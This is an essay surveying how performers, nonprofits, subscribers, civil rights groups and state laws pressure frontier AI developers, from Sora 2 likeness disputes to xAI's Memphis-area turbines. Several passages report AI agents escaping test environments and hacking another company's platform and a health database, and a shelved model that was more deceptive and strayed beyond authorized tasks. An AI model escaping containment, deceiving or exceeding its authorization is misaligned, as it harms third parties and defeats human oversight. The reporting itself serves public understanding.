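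But those rights existed before September 30, and OpenAI launched anyway. The early videos also featured John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X, Kurt Cobain and Princess Diana, who all died within the past 70 years. If fear of lawsuits had been decisive, OpenAI would probably have blocked everyone who died in that period. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* reports that other famous historical figures remained available after the pause on King. The law on likenesses varies by state, so some estates had weaker claims than others. Legal risk may better explain why copyright owners, who can rely on a single federal law, got an opt-in rule while estates had to ask for a block.

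Fame clearly helped by bringing press coverage, which Brayden King's research on boycotts showed to be a good predictor of concessions. It also made the remedy easier, because a company can put a celebrity's name on a list of forbidden prompts. But Kennedy is about as famous as Martin Luther King, so fame can't be the full explanation either. The King estate had made a specific request, and videos that insulted a civil rights leader were unusually hard to defend.

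OpenAI's commercial interest in Hollywood best explains the joint statement. The company had contacted studios and talent agencies about the opt-out process around the time of the launch, and later planned a partnership with Disney worth about $1 billion. It therefore had good reason not to fight the union whose members appear in the studios' films. This is an inference from OpenAI's interests, since no public document shows how the company weighed them. Commercial interest also doesn't explain the pause on videos of King, whose estate had no comparable business to offer.

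The performers' demands were also easy for OpenAI to meet. It lost almost nothing by blocking Cranston, and the joint statement let it present a failure as a collaboration. But OpenAI did not give the families an opt-in rule for everyone who had died, which would have removed some of the app's most popular material. In 30 seconds of scrolling, a 404 Media reporter came across many videos of dead celebrities rapping, including Tupac Shakur and Kobe Bryant.

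### The same complaint without a union

One woman who had allowed strangers to use her cameo found a video that showed her pregnant. Its creator had filled a profile with similar videos of women, which she recognized as fetish content. Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted her account, doubted that any filter could anticipate every fetish.

She had agreed to let others use her face, so the consent system had worked as OpenAI designed it, but she had not agreed to this use. A nudity filter would probably miss a video of a clothed pregnant woman, and the controls introduced on October 5 would have helped only if she had thought to forbid such videos in advance.

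She could at least see the video, because Sora showed people every clip made with their cameo and let them delete it. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual video elsewhere may never find out. Business & Human Rights Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits* includes the argument that controls inside an app are not enough, because most people have no practical way to find or contest fakes of themselves elsewhere online. Cranston, by contrast, had agents and a union to take up his complaint.

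In November 2025 Public Citizen, an established consumer advocacy group, took up the women's complaint and wrote to OpenAI and Congress demanding that the company withdraw Sora 2. Fortune (2025) reported the group's concern that women were still facing harassment through fetish videos, and noted that the strongest opposition to the app had come from Hollywood. OpenAI kept the app running. The comparison with Cranston is imperfect because Public Citizen asked for far more than he did, but it also had nothing that OpenAI wanted to buy or license.

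OpenAI later weakened its protection for private individuals by letting an uploader's word replace the person's own permission. At launch, it restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people. By March 2026, users could upload pictures of family and friends and turn them into videos if they declared that everyone shown had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos and continued to block public figures.

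### What remains of the agreement

On March 24, 2026, one day after publishing that page, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The app shut on April 26, and the company planned to end outside developers' access on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a shift toward business products. Nothing suggests that the performers or Public Citizen caused the closure.

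The planned Disney partnership also ended. Videos that users had already downloaded stayed in circulation, and no block or takedown request could affect them. "The consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone," said a critic named Gregory, quoted in Business & Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*.

OpenAI's promises about Sora remained after the product ended, but they no longer applied to anything. They had always been hard to enforce because the joint statement set no penalties, inspections or end date. It also committed only OpenAI, while competitors such as Google and xAI continued to develop video models. Sean Astin, the union's president, seems to have recognized the problem, as he said that the policy "must be durable" and wanted the protections "enshrined in law."

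He was referring to the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against copying people's voices and likenesses without permission. OpenAI and the performers all endorsed it, but it was still pending in Congress at the time, so nobody could sue under it. California's laws are already in force, though it is less clear how far they apply to a company whose customers make the videos.

SAG-AFTRA has won firmer terms from other companies. In 2024 it signed an agreement on consent and pay with Ethovox, a voice-AI company owned by voice actors. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (Smizer and Thomas, 2026) describes the terms on AI and digital replicas in the union's new video game contract. These contracts bind the companies that sign them, but OpenAI does not employ actors to make Sora's videos, so the union could not simply bargain with it as it does with a studio.

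That could change if Sora returns. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* revealed talks about the model's future. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, reports that OpenAI may hand it to a start-up founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox executive. The founders want to sell it as a tool for professional filmmakers. Many of these filmmakers hire actors under union contracts, so SAG-AFTRA might have more influence over the tool's use than it had over a consumer app. OpenAI and the start-up had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model itself. Nothing reported about the talks indicates that a new owner would have to keep the promises OpenAI made to Cranston or King's family.

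## What outside groups can reach at frontier AI developers

OpenAI listened to SAG-AFTRA partly because it hoped to do business with Hollywood. Frontier AI developers also need paying customers, investors, electricity, courts that do not restrain them and lawmakers who let them keep working. In 2026 people tried to use nearly all of these needs to put pressure on developers, though not always to make AI safer.

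### Customers who object to a slowdown

AI developers look vulnerable on Baron's checklist. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do much the same things, so subscribers can easily switch, and campaigners can quote the companies' own statements about safety. But the clearest case of customers changing a developer's decision was when they got OpenAI to briefly bring back GPT-4o, which was less safe than the model that had replaced it.

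In September 2026, subscribers went to court over the pace of AI development. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Musk's chatbot, Grok, sued the companies for themselves and a proposed nationwide class. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes their argument that the companies had illegally agreed to compete less and that this would make subscriptions worth less.

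Antitrust law lets any company slow down by itself, but it restricts agreements between competitors to give customers less. The companies can reply that supporting an essay in public is not an agreement, and nothing reported so far commits any of them to a particular pace. Amodei had already asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for safety talks, but Altman didn't think the companies needed to wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an exemption, arguing that the companies could use it to collude.

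The subscribers are concerned about safety as well as their own convenience. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety, and the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. The suit could still discourage cooperation on safety long before a judge rules on it, because a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damages.

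### A lawsuit to freeze AI development

On November 12, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to impose a much stricter limit than any the companies had discussed. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, which had earlier tried to get Sora 2 withdrawn. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, xAI.

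EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two court orders the nonprofits want. One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their best on the day of the filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable systems without human control.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek a court order against an unlawful or unfair business practice, but not damages. They have to show that the practice cost them money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That may be enough to give them standing, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar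 loss from a doctors' association in 2023.

Showing that the companies are acting unlawfully will be harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs object to five practices, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. Hacking is already illegal, but no law specifically bans building a more capable model. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal claim against activities that endanger a whole community.

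Much of the evidence outside groups use comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly." It also describes an incident in July in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later.

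Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe before it happens. The proposed freeze would also be hard to supervise because a judge would need a way to compare models' capabilities. An update that made a model both safer and more capable would violate the order. An order about containing agents during tests would be narrower and easier to tie to harm that has already occurred. No court had ruled on the nonprofits' request by mid-November.

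Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, and on September 28 he asked the court to bar it from developing new models without outside approval. He argued that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The request was pending in mid-November.

*Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused training the week before Florida's September request. Bot Mutiny, relaying Reuters, instead reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after Florida's filing. Fortune reported the pause on September 26 and linked it to another escape by OpenAI's agents. Florida's June lawsuit may have made OpenAI more cautious, but the escape is a much more direct explanation for the pause.

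### Investors and Anthropic's warning

Frontier developers need enormous amounts of money, so investors could have a lot of influence over them. Anthropic had to tell investors about its risks when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it warned that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. It also disclosed that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy.

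These warnings do not seem to have put investors off. Anthropic had warned that its product might cause uninsurable harm, and the nonprofits had asked a court to freeze the product's development. Four days after the filing, and two days after the nonprofits sued, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

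Investors may not have taken the insurance warning as a forecast. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly because shareholders can sue over risks they conceal. Disclosure can still help outsiders, and the nonprofits quoted the warning in their complaint two days after Anthropic filed the disclosure.

Now that Anthropic is listed, campaigners can also try to win over its shareholders. Fioretti and colleagues found that such campaigns are most useful several months before an annual meeting. Anthropic is also a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but this gives outsiders little direct power. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, even if the company's AI has harmed other people, and at a listed company they generally need about $2 million in shares.

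### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A data center needs land, electricity and permits, so local residents may have legal rights against an AI developer even if they never use its products. In the best-known dispute, xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, without waiting for air permits.

Gas turbines emit fine particles, along with nitrogen oxides that help form smog. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, links this pollution to asthma, heart problems and some cancers. An air permit matters because it can require pollution controls, and because residents usually get a chance to object before the agency grants it.

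The NAACP, the largest American civil rights organization, worked with local groups and the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) to challenge xAI's turbines, first in Memphis, near historically Black neighborhoods. In June 2025 the NAACP sent a letter threatening to sue. Two weeks later, the county health department still gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, according to *Permit for xAI’s data center blatantly violates Clean Air Act, NAACP says*. The groups appealed to the local air pollution board.

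For its second data center, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In February 2026 the NAACP notified the company that 27 turbines there were violating the Clean Air Act. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* reports that xAI responded by adding six more, which were large enough to count as a major source of pollution by themselves.

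| | Memphis, Tennessee | Southaven, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | The first Colossus data center | Colossus 2, in South Memphis |
| Permit | 15 turbines, July 2025 | 41 turbines, by April 2026 |
| What the groups found | Images suggesting more turbines than the permit allowed | 27 turbines without a permit in February 2026, and 33 by May |
| What they tried | Appeal to the local air board | Appeal against the state permit, and a federal lawsuit |
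| What xAI removed | About half of its early turbines, after the site got more grid power | No turbines are known to have left because of the lawsuit |

The groups' role in the removal of turbines in Memphis is unclear. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that supported the project, announced in May 2025 that about half of the turbines would be removed because a new substation had connected the site to the grid. SELC had published aerial images of the turbines the month before, and the bad publicity may have led xAI to remove them sooner. But the company had called the turbines temporary from the start.

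The NAACP sued over the Southaven turbines in April 2026. The plaintiffs estimate that the first 27 could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Development Docket's *NAACP Sues xAI Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines Powering Memphis-Area Data Center* (2026). That might make the plant the largest industrial source of these pollutants in an area that already fails national smog standards. The estimate is of potential emissions, so actual emissions may be lower.

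The dispute continued after Mississippi issued a permit for 41 turbines. NAACP lawyers say state regulators ignored the turbines already running and wrongly claimed that all of them had pollution controls. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) describes a separate challenge to the permit, which the NAACP brought with Young, Gifted & Green and the Safe and Sound Coalition.

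The federal case is a *citizen suit*, in which private parties enforce an environmental law that the government has not enforced. They must first notify the government, which can block the suit by taking adequate action against the violation. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reports that the NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, or about $45 million a year. A frontier developer could probably afford that, so an order to shut down the turbines would be a greater threat.

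In this case, the federal government sided with the company. It argued that Grok was important to national security, according to RTTNews, and asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit. She refused, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the suit.

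On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that xAI's turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, even though they were still on the trailers that had delivered them. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue and that citizen suits are constitutional. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the ruling did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

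If the Supreme Court accepted xAI's constitutional argument, environmental groups nationwide would lose one of their main ways to challenge polluters when the government won't. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that citizen suits hand law enforcement to private citizens, and a legal expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks the current Court is closer to that view than the Court was in his lifetime.

The turbine dispute may affect other frontier developers, because SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. But winning it would not give residents a say over what any of these companies do with their computers. xAI could comply by installing pollution controls or connecting to the grid, and still train the same models. The government's involvement suggests that this kind of pressure could become harder to apply as AI becomes more useful to the military.

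### Three state laws and who can use them

Lawmakers can reach what happens inside an AI company more directly, and three states have passed laws for large frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes all three, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains the Illinois auditing rule.

| Law | In force | What large developers must do | What an affected person can do |
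|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Report an incident to the state, but not sue for a violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Complain to the attorney general, but not sue for a violation |
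| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Meet broadly similar duties, and undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Complain to the state; no right to sue is known |

Affected people can't bring a case themselves under the California and New York laws. If a developer failed to report an incident that injured someone, that person would have to persuade the attorney general to act. Penalties are also low for companies of this size, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York. California's chatbot law, by contrast, lets anyone injured by a violation sue.

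One argument for leaving enforcement to the state is that an attorney general can see confidential reports. Another is that private suits over vague safety commitments could lead companies to publish as little as possible. But state officials may have other priorities, and developers mostly write their own safety frameworks.

Affected people may still benefit indirectly. SB 53 protects employees who warn of serious danger, and the states' case against Meta showed how much an insider's documents can help. If a company ignored its published framework, a plaintiff could also quote the framework against it. The nonprofits' approach might allow private groups to sue over a violation of SB 53, since California's Unfair Competition Law often lets people rely on statutes that they can't enforce directly. No court is known to have decided whether this would work for SB 53.

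OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on September 29 that calls for companies to commission outside safety checks. EconoTimes reports that the accord has no mandatory timeline or penalties, so outside groups can cite it as another pledge but gain little else from it. The Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections makes binding rules more likely.

### Safety decisions made inside the companies

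Two major safety decisions of late 2026 have no known connection to an affected community. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of *alignment*, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

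*Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) covered OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra together with Florida's request, made the same day, for a court order against the company. The timing is poor evidence that one caused the other. OpenAI attributed the decision to test results, and Florida had asked for limits on all new models, not for the withdrawal of this one. Users could not have campaigned against the model's behavior because they had never used it.

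Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei attributed the delay to security and alignment work and said no incident had prompted it. The nonprofits had sued 18 days earlier, but they wanted an indefinite freeze, and Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September. Public alarm may well have made both companies more cautious, though that would be hard to trace to any particular group.

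The delay may not reduce the danger much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, so much of the work can go on without the training run. As with other voluntary changes, no outside body enforces the delay.

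### Could outside pressure reduce catastrophic risk?

Most of the disputes so far concern harm to particular people or places. Catastrophic risk is larger in scale. SB 53, for example, covers the risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. There are three main reasons to doubt that the methods used by cyclists, couriers and parents would work against such a risk.

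**Nobody has suffered the catastrophe yet.** Parents could hold up photographs of their children at a Senate hearing, and the families suing over chatbots could show what had happened to one person. A future catastrophe could harm almost everyone, but few people have a reason to make it their main concern, and they have no injury to show a court. The subscribers have a more conventional claim, because a subscription that loses value is a present financial loss.

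However, people can sometimes act before the worst happens. Brian Wiedenmeier complained about Uber's right turns before one of its cars was known to have hit a cyclist in San Francisco, and BRCA Sisterhood reported its exposed member list without proof that anyone had misused it. Facebook's moderators asked for health screening before many of them had become ill. AI agents have also begun to cause harm on a smaller scale, affecting the company hacked in July and an Australian government health database. The victims could demand better containment, which might also help prevent a larger disaster.

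This reply works best for dangers that give some warning. A series of small escapes may lead companies to improve their test environments, but it would not necessarily reveal a model that behaved well until it could do serious damage. Affected communities might also be unable to organize after such damage.

**Outsiders can't see what happens inside AI developers.** A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before the public knows it exists. OpenAI itself did not notice the July hack for days, so outsiders had little chance of catching it sooner. By contrast, New York's couriers knew what the apps paid them, and anyone with a Facebook account could check a group's member list.

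Lawsuits can uncover some of this, as they did with Meta's internal records. The state laws also provide for incident reports, whistleblower protection and, in Illinois, audits. Under SB 53, large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Data centers are much harder to hide than models, and the NAACP's lawyers used thermal drone footage to show which turbines were running at Southaven. Such monitoring can suggest how much computing a company is doing, but not whether that computing is safe. Most of the better sources depend on employees, auditors or officials with access that affected communities lack.

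**A company that slows down alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage.** A developer that accepts a costly limit may lose customers and researchers to a competitor that refuses it, and that competitor may create the same danger anyway. Each company therefore has a reason to refuse, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. If they try to agree on limits together, they risk an antitrust suit like the one the subscribers brought.

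OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a company can make some sacrifices alone, but shelving one model or waiting six weeks are much smaller sacrifices than stopping for years. For larger sacrifices, the obvious solution is a rule that covers every competitor, which is why the nonprofits sued five developers at once. A law or court order would also avoid the subscribers' main objection, which is that companies would be setting the limits privately. Meta's settlement offers another approach, since some of its payments and limits depend on whether Meta's rivals accept similar terms.

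None of these would bind a developer in China, so covering the whole race would also require an international agreement. They could still reduce the danger from American developers, whose models are the most capable. An affected community is more likely to win rules about testing and containment than a complete freeze, because such rules cost the companies less and can address incidents that have already happened.
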